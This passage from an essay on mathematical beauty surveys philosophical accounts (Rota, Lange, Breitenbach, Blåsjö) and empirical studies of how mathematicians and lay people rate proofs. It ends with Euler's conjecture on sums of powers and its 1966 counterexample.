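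His most important objection is that Rota confuses beauty with what produces it. Someone who calls a symmetrical vase beautiful is expressing the pleasure that its symmetry gives, but "beautiful" doesn't mean "symmetrical". In the same way, a proof may be beautiful because it enlightens without "beautiful" meaning "enlightening". Rota could concede this and lose little. If only enlightenment caused the pleasure, the pleasure would always indicate enlightenment, whatever the word meant. But if brevity, symmetry, surprise or a famous name can also cause it, then the more often they do, the weaker the pleasure is as evidence of enlightenment.

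Montano also complains that Rota has no single account of aesthetic words. Rota connects ugliness with the feeling that a proof isn't yet the definitive one, and he treats elegance as a matter of presentation. On this account, a proof could fail to be beautiful for one reason and fail to be ugly for an unrelated one.

### Beauty as a real response

The literal account is older than the word "aesthetics", which Alexander Baumgarten introduced in 1735. Francis Hutcheson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, held that we have a sense of beauty that responds to uniformity amidst variety. He gave theorems as examples, since one theorem contains infinitely many particular truths. Euclid's theorem on primes covers every finite list of primes at once. Montano objects that this account makes all theorems beautiful and so allows for no ugly mathematics.

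According to *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs*, Kant once allowed that a geometrical demonstration could be beautiful because it was short, complete and easy to understand. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) he resisted the idea, because he had come to think that beauty depends on feeling and not on knowledge. Angela Breitenbach argues that his mature theory nevertheless has room for beautiful proofs. To work through a demonstration, a person has to use her imagination freely and try out constructions that no rule dictates. When this leads to an insight, her intellectual capacities are working in harmony, and she feels the harmony as pleasure. On this view, the beauty belongs more to the activity of proving than to the finished text.

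Todd sees two problems here. People call the mathematics beautiful, not their own thinking, and it is unclear why the pleasure should count as aesthetic rather than as intellectual satisfaction. He answers the first by saying that someone doing a proof attends to the proof, and so credits it with the qualities she feels, even though her own mental processes cause the feeling. The second is the reductive challenge again, and Breitenbach can meet it only by defending Kant's general theory of beauty.

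Breitenbach gives beauty a limited role in research. In her view, scientists who look for beautiful theories are looking for theories that provide understanding, which any successful theory must do. She adds that a theory can provide understanding without being true.

Adam Rieger defends the literal account differently. According to Breitenbach and Rizza, he argues that mathematics and art can both try to tell us, in an aesthetically valuable way, how things are. This weakens the first half of Todd's dilemma, since readers can admire a biography's style for its own sake even though a good biography has to be accurate.

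In *A Definition of Mathematical Beauty and Its History*, Blåsjö defines a beautiful proof as one "which the mind can play its way through with a natural grace". The reader of such a proof, which he calls *cognisable*, grasps the whole and sees what each detail is for. In an ugly proof, the reader works through computations, lists of cases or arbitrary tricks and can check each step, but never sees where the argument is going.

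Alan Cain, the editor of Hardy's *Apology*, compares ugly proofs to Greek plays in which a god, lowered onto the stage by a crane, resolves a hopeless plot. He thinks a proof is ugly when a construction or definition arrives in the same way, so that the reader can find no reason for it inside the proof. Menelaus' theorem, for example, states that if a straight line crosses the three sides of a triangle, extended where necessary, the ratios in which it divides them multiply to 1. The theorem treats the three corners alike, but one common proof draws an extra line through corner *A*. Einstein found this proof unsatisfying because it "favors, for no reason, the vertex A".

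The domino proof is a useful test of Cain's idea. The chessboard colouring also comes from outside the problem, which doesn't mention colours. But the reader sees the reason for it almost immediately, because a domino always covers two neighbouring squares, which differ in colour. So a surprising step spoils a proof only if it stays mysterious, which may also explain how Hardy could want both unexpectedness and inevitability.

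If beauty is how easily a mind takes in a whole argument, then a proof's beauty is evidence that people with a certain training can grasp it. This has some bearing on correctness, since an argument that readers can see as a whole is probably easier to check. Beauty alone is not evidence of whether the theorem matters.

### Beauty and explanation

Carlo Cellucci connects beauty with understanding without treating the two words as synonyms. He argues that a theorem or a demonstration is beautiful when it provides understanding, and that this makes beauty useful in discovery, because a mathematician can use it to decide which hypotheses to pursue. Applying this to hypotheses is difficult, though, because a hypothesis, unlike a proved theorem, can help us understand something only if it turns out to be true. On Cellucci's account, beauty is therefore a reason to test a hypothesis but not yet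 a reason to believe it.

In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, Marc Lange (2016) asks why some proofs explain a theorem while others only establish it. He takes an example from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. Someone picks a number *p* at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and makes a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. She tosses it 2,000 times. Every possible number of heads, from 0 to 2,000, has the same probability, 1/2001. In general, for *n* tosses, each of the *n* + 1 possible totals has probability 1/(*n* + 1).

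One can prove this by calculation. For a given *p*, any particular sequence of tosses with *r* heads has probability *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ. There are *n*!/(*r*!(*n* − *r*)!) such sequences, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Since *p* can be anything between 0 and 1, we average over all its values by integrating, and repeated integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ d*p* = *r*!(*n* − *r*)!/(*n* + 1)!

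Multiplying this by the number of sequences cancels nearly everything and leaves

*n*!/(*n* + 1)! = 1/(*n* + 1).

The proof is correct, but *r* vanishes at the end for no visible reason. Zeitz wrote that it "magically produced" the answer.

The other proof needs no calculus. To toss a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, one can draw a new random number between 0 and 1 and count it as heads if it is less than *p*. The experiment then consists of *n* + 1 random numbers, the first of which is *p*, and the number of heads is the number of later draws smaller than *p*. Since all the numbers are drawn in the same way, *p* is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so every total from 0 to *n* is equally likely. With two tosses, for example, *p* is the smallest, middle or largest of three numbers, which gives no heads, one head or two heads, each with probability 1/3.

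According to Lange, the second proof explains the result because it starts from the feature that made the result striking, which is that all the totals are equally likely. The proof traces this evenness to an evenness in how the numbers are drawn. If the answer had been a complicated formula in *n* and *r*, there would have been nothing in particular to explain, and any proof would have been good enough.

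The line between calculating and explaining is not perfectly sharp. One integration by parts shows that *r* heads and *r* + 1 heads are equally likely. All the totals are therefore equally likely, and since their probabilities add up to 1, each is 1/(*n* + 1). This proof is short and makes the equal likelihood central, but the reader still doesn't learn why a factor from the integral has to cancel a factor from the counting. Lange allows for such borderline cases.

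The striking feature need not be a symmetry. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator's keypad forwards and then backwards gives a number such as 123321 or 951159. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. Checking them one by one makes the result look like a coincidence. The explanatory proof uses the fact that in every case the three digits go up or down in equal steps, *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The number is then 1221 × (91*a* + 10*d*), and 1221 is 33 × 37. Other results may have no explanation. The decimal expansion of the constant *e* begins 2.718281828, and mathematicians regard the immediate repetition of 1828 as an accident.

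Lange conjectures that all explanatory proofs are beautiful, or at least not ugly, and that they owe their beauty to whatever makes them explain. He does not claim that all beautiful proofs are explanatory, since a proof could be beautiful for other reasons. If he is right, ugliness is more informative than beauty, because an ugly proof cannot be explanatory. But an ugly proof does not guarantee that a better one exists, because the theorem may have no explanation. Lange suggests this possibility for Morley's theorem, which states that the lines dividing the angles of any triangle into three equal parts meet in the corners of an equilateral triangle. He calls the theorem beautiful and says that every known proof leaves it mysterious.

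In *Mathematical Proofs*, Giaquinto (2016) argues that there is reason to doubt that explanatory proofs tend to be beautiful, and too little evidence to say whether beautiful proofs tend to be explanatory. If he is right, we cannot infer from a proof's ugliness that it is unlikely to be explanatory.

Manya Raman-Sundström and Lars-Daniel Öhman also try to say what connects a proof with its theorem. As Breitenbach and Rizza describe their work, they treat *fit* as a property of the proof. A proof fits its theorem directly if it uses the same terms as the theorem and tools of suitable power. They find that Euclid's geometrical proof of Pythagoras' theorem fits better than a modern trigonometric one. Todd's fittingness, by contrast, is a feeling. Breitenbach and Rizza ask whether the feeling regularly occurs when the property is present. If it does, the feeling could be a way to detect fit,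 and someone could measure how accurate it is.

### Do philosophers explain beauty away?

Blåsjö thinks philosophers have approached the subject in bad faith. He begins with the mathematician Hermann Weyl's remark that he had always tried to unite the true and the beautiful but usually chose the beautiful when he had to choose. Blåsjö writes that mathematicians smile at this and philosophers are horrified. In his view, analytic philosophers want to see mathematics and science as models of rationality, so they try to turn beauty into something respectable, such as simplicity, symmetry or past success. He mainly criticises James McAllister, who argues that scientists come to find beautiful what has worked before, but he also accuses Montano, Lange and Breitenbach of coming close to the mathematicians' view and then retreating from it to protect rationality.

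A bad motive does not make an argument wrong, and the philosophers can also reply that the camps don't divide where Blåsjö says they do. He treats Rota as the leading spokesman for the mathematicians, but Dutilh Novaes calls Rota's account reductive in *The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs* (2015), and Montano attacks it on that ground. Montano, Breitenbach and Rieger, all philosophers, defend the literal account. Weinberg, a physicist, made the racehorse comparison, in which praise of beauty is an opinion about an objective fact.

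Another reply is that Blåsjö's definition may be open to his own complaint. Defining a beautiful proof as one the mind can grasp as a whole replaces beauty with a fact about human thinking. He could answer that grasping a proof in this way is itself the pleasant experience, so the definition doesn't explain beauty away, but Rota could say the same of enlightenment.

Blåsjö has a stronger point when he argues that his account explains both beauty and ugliness, since a proof is beautiful when the mind can take it in and ugly when it can't. Montano, he says, explains the ugliness of the computer proof of the four-colour theorem by gaps in the experience of reading it, but explains the beauty of other mathematics by properties such as symmetry or a small number of steps. Blåsjö asks why these properties, and not others, should please us. Lange has part of an answer, because on his theory symmetry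 matters only when people notice it. He accepts that extraterrestrials who noticed different features ought to find different proofs explanatory. His theory therefore also depends on the human mind, though he doesn't say why we notice what we do.

Blåsjö also questions whether beauty needs a justification. People watch films and read novels for pleasure, and he sees no reason why mathematicians shouldn't pursue ideas in the same spirit. Pleasure is a good reason to do beautiful mathematics, but it is no reason to expect the mathematics to be true or important.

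Dutilh Novaes doubts that mathematicians' testimony can settle what they mean by "beautiful". People have limited knowledge of why they use the words they do, and some mathematicians may use this one as a stand-in for understanding while others use it literally. She proposes *functional beauty* to reconcile the accounts, an idea that Paterson (2013), in *The Aesthetics of Mathematical Proofs*, had already applied to proofs. We judge a tool's looks partly in light of its purpose, and Paterson argues that we see proofs the same way, as things people make and use. The uses Paterson lists are certifying that a theorem is true, connecting it with others, explaining it, convincing people and supplying tools for further work. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem certifies its theorem but explains very little, so a mathematician who finds it ugly may be judging it as an explanation rather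 than as a certificate.

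## What do experiments show about judgements of beauty?

Philosophers who write about beautiful proofs often present an example, call it beautiful or explanatory, and count on their readers to agree. Matthew Inglis, who studies mathematical thinking at Loughborough University, and the philosopher Andrew Aberdein doubted that philosophers could rely on this agreement. Over the past dozen years, they and other researchers have asked mathematicians, students and members of the public to rate pieces of mathematics, and compared their answers.

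David Wells had made a start with his survey of 1990. He invited readers of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* to rate the beauty of 24 theorems from 0 to 10, and 68 replied. As Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, describe the results, three theorems came out on top:

- *e*^(*iπ*) = −1, which ties together three of the best-known constants in mathematics;
- Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes;
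- *V* + *F* = *E* + 2, which relates the corners, faces and edges of a solid (for a cube, 8 + 6 = 12 + 2).

One of Srinivasa Ramanujan's identities about partitions came last. A partition is a way of writing a whole number as a sum, so 4 has five of them (4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1). The identity equates an infinite series with a fraction built from two infinite products, one raised to the fifth power and the other to the sixth. It implies the striking fact that the number of partitions of each of 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on is a multiple of 5 (the first three are 5, 30 and 135), but few people would see that at a glance.

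Wells's ranking fits the old view that mathematical beauty is simplicity. The mathematician Michael Atiyah held that elegance and simplicity are more or less the same thing. Some of Wells's respondents marked down the theorem that every prime of the form 4*n* + 1 is the sum of two squares in exactly one way (13 = 4 + 9, for example) because it lacks a simple proof, even though Wells had listed the theorems without their proofs. But the three top-ranked theorems are also among the most famous in mathematics, so respondents may have been rating their reputation. Wells called the survey too small and crude to support strong conclusions.

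### Which words go with "beautiful"

Inglis and Aberdein recruited 255 mathematicians, 146 of them doctoral students, through American university departments. To get ratings of particular proofs rather than general opinions, they asked each participant to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate, on a five-point scale, how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it.

Inglis and Aberdein analysed the ratings with factor analysis, a method psychologists use to study personality. It looks for groups of measurements that rise and fall together. Men's height, arm length and leg length do so, for example, and a single factor, body size, can stand in for all three. Inglis and Aberdein found four such factors in the ratings of proofs, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. A fifth consisted of words such as "careless" and "flimsy" that hardly any participants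 applied to the proof they had chosen. The five factors together accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

"Beautiful" was in the aesthetics group, along with "striking", "ingenious" and "deep". "Simple" was in the intricacy group, as an opposite of intricacy. The researchers also calculated the correlation between each word and "beautiful". A correlation of 1 means that two ratings put the proofs in exactly the same order, 0 means that one rating doesn't help predict the other, and a negative correlation means that proofs rated higher on one tend to be rated lower on the other.

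| Word | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| pleasing | 0.68 |
| ingenious | 0.60 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| fruitful | 0.35 |
| definitive | 0.26 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| difficult | 0.08 |
| dull | −0.47 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

The association between calling a proof beautiful and calling it simple was too small to distinguish from zero. Mathematicians who called a proof beautiful were about as likely to call it difficult as to call it simple.

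Inglis and Aberdein suspect that many mathematicians link beauty with simplicity because of how memory works. People remember simple sentences better than complicated ones, and the same may be true of proofs. If so, a mathematician who tries to think of beautiful proofs will recall the simple ones first and conclude that simplicity made them beautiful. Inglis and Aberdein also cite an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. About three-quarters of the time people failed to notice, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. If mathematicians' explanations of their taste are no more reliable, the testimony of Poincaré and Hadamard is weak evidence about how beauty works, even if it is sincere.

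The result counts against a crude version of the old view, but not against Hardy's. Hardy used "economy" to mean that the tools are simple *relative to the conclusion*. A forty-page proof of a theorem that mathematicians expected to need four hundred would be economical in this sense, but not simple.

The results give mixed support to philosophers' claims about mathematical beauty. Rota held that "beautiful" means "enlightening". Ratings for the two words do correlate, but "elegant" and "pleasing" correlate significantly more strongly with "beautiful", which is odd if he is right. He also thought that beauty does not come in degrees, but 73 per cent of participants chose one of the three middle options when they rated their proof for beauty. Lange conjectured that explanatory proofs are beautiful, or at least not ugly. The correlation of 0.20 between "explanatory" and "beautiful" gives this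 little support, though participants may have taken "explanatory" to mean "well explained" rather than Lange's "shows why the theorem is true". They tended to use the word for proofs that they also found precise, useful and not too intricate.

One weakness of the design is that each person rated one proof in one sitting, so someone who liked a proof could have approved of every flattering word. That can't fully explain the results, since ratings of precision and utility varied largely independently of ratings of beauty. A second weakness is that everyone rated a different proof, so the study shows how mathematicians use words together but not whether they agree about a given proof.

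### How far mathematicians agree about one proof

To test agreement, the same researchers needed everyone to rate the same proof. They made a short questionnaire from the adjectives that best represented each group, with four for aesthetics: "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking". A person's aesthetic score is the sum of their ratings for these four words and ranges from 4 to 20, with 12 as the midpoint.

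For *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein gave the questionnaire to 112 mathematicians, most of them pure mathematicians, along with a proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. According to the theorem, if a finite set of points in a plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them.

To prove it, draw every line that passes through at least two of the points. Pair each line with each point of the set that is not on it, and choose the pair with the smallest distance between point and line. Call this point *P* and this line *ℓ*. The claim is that *ℓ* passes through exactly two of the points.

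Suppose it passes through three or more. Let *Q* be the place on *ℓ* nearest to *P*. At least two of the three points lie on the same side of *Q*, though one of them may be at *Q* itself. Call the one nearer to *Q* *A* and the farther one *B*, and look at the line through *P* and *B*. Calculating the area of the triangle *PAB* in two ways shows that

distance from *A* to the line *PB* = *PQ* × *AB*/*PB*.

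*AB* is no longer than *QB*, and *QB* is shorter than *PB*, because *PB* is the longest side of the right-angled triangle *PQB*. The distance from *A* to the line *PB* is therefore less than *PQ*, which contradicts the fact that *PQ* was the smallest distance of all.

Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler called this proof "simply the best" in *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Their collection was inspired by Paul Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the perfect proofs. But about 60 per cent of Inglis and Aberdein's participants gave the proof an aesthetic score below the midpoint, and about 32 per cent gave it a score above. The participants fell into three rough groups, of whom 51 admired the proof on most counts, 25 thought it useful but not aesthetically remarkable, and 36 gave it low marks for everything. Neither their field nor their seniority predicted what they thought.

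Careless answering can't explain this spread, because individuals were consistent across the four aesthetic words. A more serious difficulty is that "beautiful" is not among the four. In the earlier study, their correlations with it ranged from 0.46 for "profound" to 0.60 for "ingenious", so a mathematician could find the proof beautiful but not at all profound and give it a middling score. The later study also used only one proof, so it can't show how much mathematicians disagree in general. It does show that they don't always agree, even about a proof that two experts had singled out for its brilliance.

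Mathematicians nevertheless often say that they agree. The physicist Paul Dirac claimed that mathematical beauty is the same in all countries and at all periods, and Rota thought it as observable as truth. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein tested whether mathematicians respond differently from one another when alone with a proof, but move towards one another's opinions when they know them. This could explain both the disagreement and the impression of agreement. The psychologist Solomon Asch had shown in the 1950s that people will misjudge even the length of a line after hearing others give the wrong answer.

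This time 194 mathematicians in Britain and the United States provided usable answers about the same proof. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers added a line saying that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians who saw the line gave the proof an average aesthetic score of 12.69, against 10.55 for those who did not. Applied mathematicians and statisticians gave nearly the same scores either way (10.43 with the line and 10.81 without). The line did not detectably change ratings of intricacy, precision or utility, so it does not seem to have made the proof look better in every respect.

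Inglis and Aberdein think the applied mathematicians did not react because fewer of them know Erdős's story. They reached this explanation after seeing the results and supported it with informal conversations with colleagues, so it still needs to be tested separately. It is not foolish to be swayed, because someone who learns that two well-informed people chose a proof for its beauty has some reason to look at it again, and may then see what they saw.

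But the effect weakens the argument from agreement. If ten mathematicians praise a theorem, but nine of them had read the tenth's praise first, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion. The most admired theorems are also the ones students hear praised, which is another reason for caution about the winners of Wells's survey.

### Proofs, paintings and piano music

Samuel Johnson, a psychologist, and Stefan Steinerberger, a mathematician, asked whether people with little mathematical training respond to proofs aesthetically at all. If they had asked for descriptions, they might have got back phrases that people had picked up from teachers. So they asked participants how similar a proof felt to a work of art. Johnson and Steinerberger (2017), in *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics*, reproduce the four arguments they used:

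- The sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … equals 1, as one can see by cutting a square into smaller and smaller pieces.
- The numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. Write the sum twice, the second time backwards, and each of the 100 columns adds up to 101. Half of 10,100 is 5,050.
- In any group of five people, two have the same number of friends within the group. If someone is friends with everybody, the possible numbers are 1 to 4, and if nobody is, they are 0 to 3. Either way, five people share four numbers.
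- The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², shown with the L-shaped borders of dots that illustrated Poincaré's idea of a law seen at a glance.

In the first study in Johnson and Steinerberger's *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty* (2019), 300 Americans recruited online rated how similar each mathematical argument was to four nineteenth-century landscape paintings. In the second, 299 others rated the arguments' similarity to four short clips of classical piano music. The results exclude about a quarter of the participants in each study, nearly all because they failed questions that checked whether they had taken in the material.

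The matches were not random. People most often paired the divided square with Albert Bierstadt's view of Yosemite, the odd numbers with John Constable's *The Hay Wain*, and the five friends with Frederic Church's *The Heart of the Andes*. But they agreed only slightly. No more than 37 per cent of participants picked the same painting as their top choice for any argument, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The median correlation between one person's ranking of the pairs and everyone else's was 0.22 for paintings and 0.09 for music.

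The researchers also report a measure of consistency, Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.93 for the paintings, where 1 would be perfect. Alpha rises with the number of people answering, so with about 230 participants, a value of 0.93 requires an average correlation of only about 0.05 between pairs of them. The average taste of a large crowd can be very stable even when two random members hardly agree. The word "universal" in the title of the first report is therefore a strong word for what Johnson and Steinerberger found.

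People may also have been matching something more superficial than beauty. In a pilot study, one of the paintings included a group of bears, and some participants paired it with the argument about friends because both involved a group. The researchers replaced the painting and later ran a third study, in which 300 new participants rated the same paintings and arguments separately on ten qualities, most of them adapted from Hardy's *Apology*. Ratings of elegance, profundity and clarity predicted ratings of beauty for both paintings and arguments. Differences in those three qualities also predicted, moderately well, which pairs people in the first study had found similar (a correlation of 0.44). This is some evidence that the matches were aesthetic. For the arguments, though, elegance was the main predictor of beauty, which explains little because "elegant" and "beautiful" are so close in meaning.

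Lay people did not find the mathematical arguments especially beautiful. Their average beauty ratings ranged from 2.56 for the argument about five friends to 4.27 for the one about odd numbers, while the paintings received between 7.25 and 8.49. Since Johnson and Steinerberger chose only arguments they considered beautiful, the studies can't show whether untrained people can tell a beautiful proof from an ugly one.

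Training seemed to matter. In the music study, people who had taken a university course beyond calculus ranked the pairs much as 28 Yale mathematics students did, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.13 for people who hadn't taken such a course. The difference fits Papert's observation that what people can enjoy in a proof depends on what they have learned. It could also mean that students pick up their teachers' taste along with the mathematics, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

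### Does beauty go with understanding?

If Rota is right that beauty is enlightenment, people who understand a proof better should find it more beautiful. In a 2022 experiment that seemed to support him, Gregor Hayn-Leichsenring and two colleagues asked 20 mathematicians and 20 lay people to arrange 64 equations from least to most aesthetic, and then asked what had influenced them. The mathematicians mentioned the meaning of the equations more often. But this result depends on people's reports of their own reasons, and the experiment with the swapped photographs cast doubt on such reports.

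In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) therefore tested understanding directly. They used Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, a standard example of a beautiful proof. It shows that no list, even an infinite one, can include every number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that someone claims to have such a list, with every number written as a decimal. Build a new number as follows. If the first digit of the first number is 5, make the new number's first digit 3, and otherwise make it 5. Do the same with the second digit of the second number, the third digit of the third, and so on. If the list begins

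0.**5**172…

0.3**3**33…

0.14**5**9…

then the new number begins 0.353. It differs from the first number in the first place, from the second in the second place, and from the *n*th number in the *n*th place, so it is nowhere on the list. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, as 0.5 is also 0.4999…, so the proof bars forms that end in an endless run of 9s.) The same construction defeats any list.

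The participants were second-year students at a British university who had just begun to study infinite sets of this kind, and 146 of them gave usable answers. They rated the proof with the four aesthetic words. They then said how well they had understood it, took a 12-question multiple-choice test, and summarised the proof in at most 40 words. Ten doctoral students compared the summaries in pairs, choosing the better one each time, and the researchers turned these choices into scores.

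Students who felt that they understood the proof gave it somewhat higher aesthetic scores (a correlation of 0.24), but aesthetic scores had almost no correlation with how well students did on the test (0.06) or how well they summarised the proof (−0.02). Both measures of understanding seem to have been sound. Students who did well on one tended to do well on the other and on the course as a whole. Students who did well on either measure also tended to rate the proof as more precise and were less likely to call it "careless" or "shallow".

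Kinnear and Inglis also separately analysed the six test questions closest to what Rota meant by enlightenment, such as whether a student could use Cantor's idea to decide whether another infinite set can be listed. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.13 with the aesthetic score, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Kinnear and Inglis argue that one counterexample refutes a general claim, so Rota's account cannot hold for all proofs. That is fair if his claim covers everyone who calls a proof beautiful, but Rota was writing about mathematicians, and he stressed the years of preparation behind their sense of beauty. Over half of the students said that they had only "vaguely understood" the proof, and they averaged less than half marks on the test, so Rota could say that few of them were in a position to be enlightened. The four words are also a problem, since a student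 can call a proof "profound" because it is hard to follow. Nor do the results rule out a weak link, because with a sample of this size the true correlation between the aesthetic score and the test score could be as high as about 0.2.

The experiment counts against using one's own feelings as a check on understanding. Inglis (2026) suggests in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)* that a pleasing proof may create a sense of understanding, whether or not that sense is accurate. Alternatively, some students may have liked the whole subject and so rated both the proof and their own grasp of it generously. On either explanation, a student who reasons "this is beautiful, so I must have understood it" is relying on two feelings that tend to occur together, and neither the test nor the summary supported that inference.

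The students' tastes varied a great deal too. Aesthetic scores for Cantor's famous proof ran from 5 to 20, with a median of 12, the midpoint of the scale. Even among students who claimed to understand it very well, scores ran from 9 to 18. Cantor's contemporaries disagreed as sharply. Leopold Kronecker was so hostile that, according to a later study of Cantor's letters, he gave the impression that Cantor was corrupting the young.

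### Symmetry and quick guesses

A feeling of understanding that doesn't depend on actual understanding may come from *processing fluency*, the ease with which the mind takes something in. People tend to enjoy and believe what they can take in easily. Poincaré thought that a beautiful combination is one that we can grasp as a whole without effort, so fluency could be the psychological basis of his sieve and could also cause it to go wrong.

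Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, ran two experiments in which people had to decide quickly whether additions made of dot patterns were correct, such as one group of dots plus another equals a third. Some of the patterns were symmetrical. People accepted the symmetrical sums more often, whether the sums were right or wrong.

The second half of this result is the important one. Symmetry might simply have made the dots easier to count. In that case people would have accepted more of the correct sums and *fewer* of the wrong ones. Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that people judge 100 correct sums and 100 wrong ones of each kind:

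| Invented case | Correct sums accepted | Wrong sums accepted | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical patterns | 70 | 30 | 140 |
| Symmetrical patterns, if symmetry helped counting | 80 | 20 | 160 |
| Symmetrical patterns, if symmetry only made people readier to say yes | 80 | 40 | 140 |

Reber and his colleagues found that symmetry made people more likely to accept a sum as correct, but no better at telling correct sums from wrong ones.

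This kind of bias can sometimes help. Suppose that outside the laboratory 80 out of every 100 symmetrical sums are correct. With the invented acceptance rates in the last row, people would accept 64 of the 80 correct sums and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they would judge 76 of the 100 correctly. With the rates in the first row they would judge only 70 correctly. But if just 20 in 100 symmetrical sums were correct, the bias would reduce their right answers from 70 to 64. Whether trusting a fluent idea helps therefore depends on how often fluent ideas are true in a given field, and an experiment with dots can't establish that for mathematics.

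Symmetry can affect judgements of quantity as well as judgements of correctness. Reber, Wurtz and colleagues (2010) report in *Polarity correspondence in comparative number magnitude judgments* that people judged symmetric numbers to be smaller than asymmetric ones.

A quick guess about dots is very different from a mathematician's considered view of a theory, which the mathematician has had time to check. But Poincaré's sieve is meant to act on ideas before the mathematician has examined them, and a bias towards ideas that are easy to take in would have the most influence at that stage. Accepted theorems would still be correct, because proofs would catch the errors, but the bias would affect which ideas anyone tried to prove.

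### What the brain scans add

*The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates* (Zeki, Romaya and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on mathematical beauty. The neurobiologist Semir Zeki, Atiyah and two others scanned the brains of 15 mathematicians while they looked at formulae that each had rated as beautiful, indifferent or ugly. The more beautiful a mathematician found a formula, the greater the activity in part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain associated with emotion. Activity in the same region rises when people find a picture or a piece of music beautiful.

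This is evidence for the literal account, on which mathematicians have a real aesthetic response, and Inglis and Aberdein cite it as such. It is not decisive, because Todd could reply that the satisfaction of solving a problem might activate the region too. According to Johnson and Steinerberger, the researchers had also planned to scan people without mathematical training, but gave up when they could not find formulae that such people thought beautiful.

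Brain scans can record that a mathematician is having a certain kind of experience, but they cannot show whether beauty is a reliable guide to truth or importance. That depends on facts about mathematics, and a person may feel the same pleasure at a false conjecture.

The ratings are more informative on this point than the scans. According to Technology Networks' *Mathematical Beauty Activates the Same Brain Regions as Great Music or Art*, the mathematicians judged an infinite series of Ramanujan's and Riemann's functional equation to be the ugliest. Riemann's equation is one of the most important in number theory. It relates the values of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, at *s* and at 1 − *s*, and so it underlies the Riemann hypothesis. A common way of writing it is

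*ζ*(*s*) = 2ˢ *π*ˢ⁻¹ sin(*πs*/2) Γ(1 − *s*) *ζ*(1 − *s*),

where Γ is a function that extends factorials to other numbers. But if one multiplies *ζ*(*s*) by suitable factors and calls the product *ξ*(*s*), the same fact becomes

*ξ*(*s*) = *ξ*(1 − *s*).

The equation is a plain statement of symmetry, so a mathematician who calls it ugly may be objecting to the notation rather than the mathematics.

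*This proof which is not one* (Wagner, 2026) argues that what counts as the same proof depends on context, which complicates any attempt to evaluate a proof from a single text or talk. Inglis and Aberdein asked their 255 participants to describe a proof as someone had written it, not as it might look after improvement. That makes the ratings easier to interpret, but mathematicians who praise an idea usually mean something that survives rewriting.

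### Ratings and later importance

The mathematician Terence Tao, as Inglis and Aberdein summarise his view, thinks that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, and that experienced mathematicians develop an "undefinable sense" that a new result belongs to a larger puzzle. If he is right, their judgements of new work should predict which results turn out to be fruitful, and an experiment could test this.

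The closest evidence in these studies on whether beauty predicts fruitfulness is the correlation of 0.35 between ratings of "beautiful" and "fruitful". But the same people gave both ratings at the same moment, so the correlation shows only that mathematicians who find a proof beautiful are somewhat more inclined to expect, or to have already seen, good consequences. Nobody in the studies described here checked years later what the rated proofs had led to. The other experiments could not have tested this, because they used theorems and proofs that were already famous, or sums that had no consequences.

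A proper test of beauty as a guide to research would require ratings of new results from many mathematicians, working separately, and the ratings would have to stay secret for a decade or two. If one line about *Proofs from THE BOOK* can raise pure mathematicians' opinion of a proof, a published list of the most beautiful new theorems would probably attract people to work on them, and their work would help make the forecast come true.

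## Are beautiful conjectures more likely to be true?

Poincaré thought that a sense of beauty acts as a sieve, selecting which unconscious ideas reach the conscious mind. His one piece of evidence was that his false flashes of insight would almost always have been elegant had they been true. But if false ideas are elegant as well as true ones, the elegance of a new idea gives little hint of whether it is true.

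The remark is one man's impression, and it covers only the ideas that reached him. Conjectures allow a better test, because mathematicians publish them before anyone knows the answer. But a conjecture is good evidence about whether beauty predicts truth only if someone called it beautiful, or cited its beauty as a reason to believe it, while it was still open. In several famous cases, the people who believed a conjecture gave reasons other than its beauty.

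### Euler's sums of powers

Two squares can add up to a square, as in 3² + 4² = 5². Leonhard Euler proved that two cubes never add up to a cube, although three can: 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³. According to D’Antonio, in *The History of Euler’s Conjecture*, he then conjectured that it takes at least *n* *n*th powers to make an *n*th power, so that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power and four fifth powers never add up to a fifth power. Euler stated the case of fourth powers in 1772, in *Observationes circa bina biquadrata quorum summam in duo alia biquadrata resolvere liceat*.

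The conjecture stood for almost two centuries. Then Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, a paper of two sentences, reported what a direct search on a computer had turned up:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

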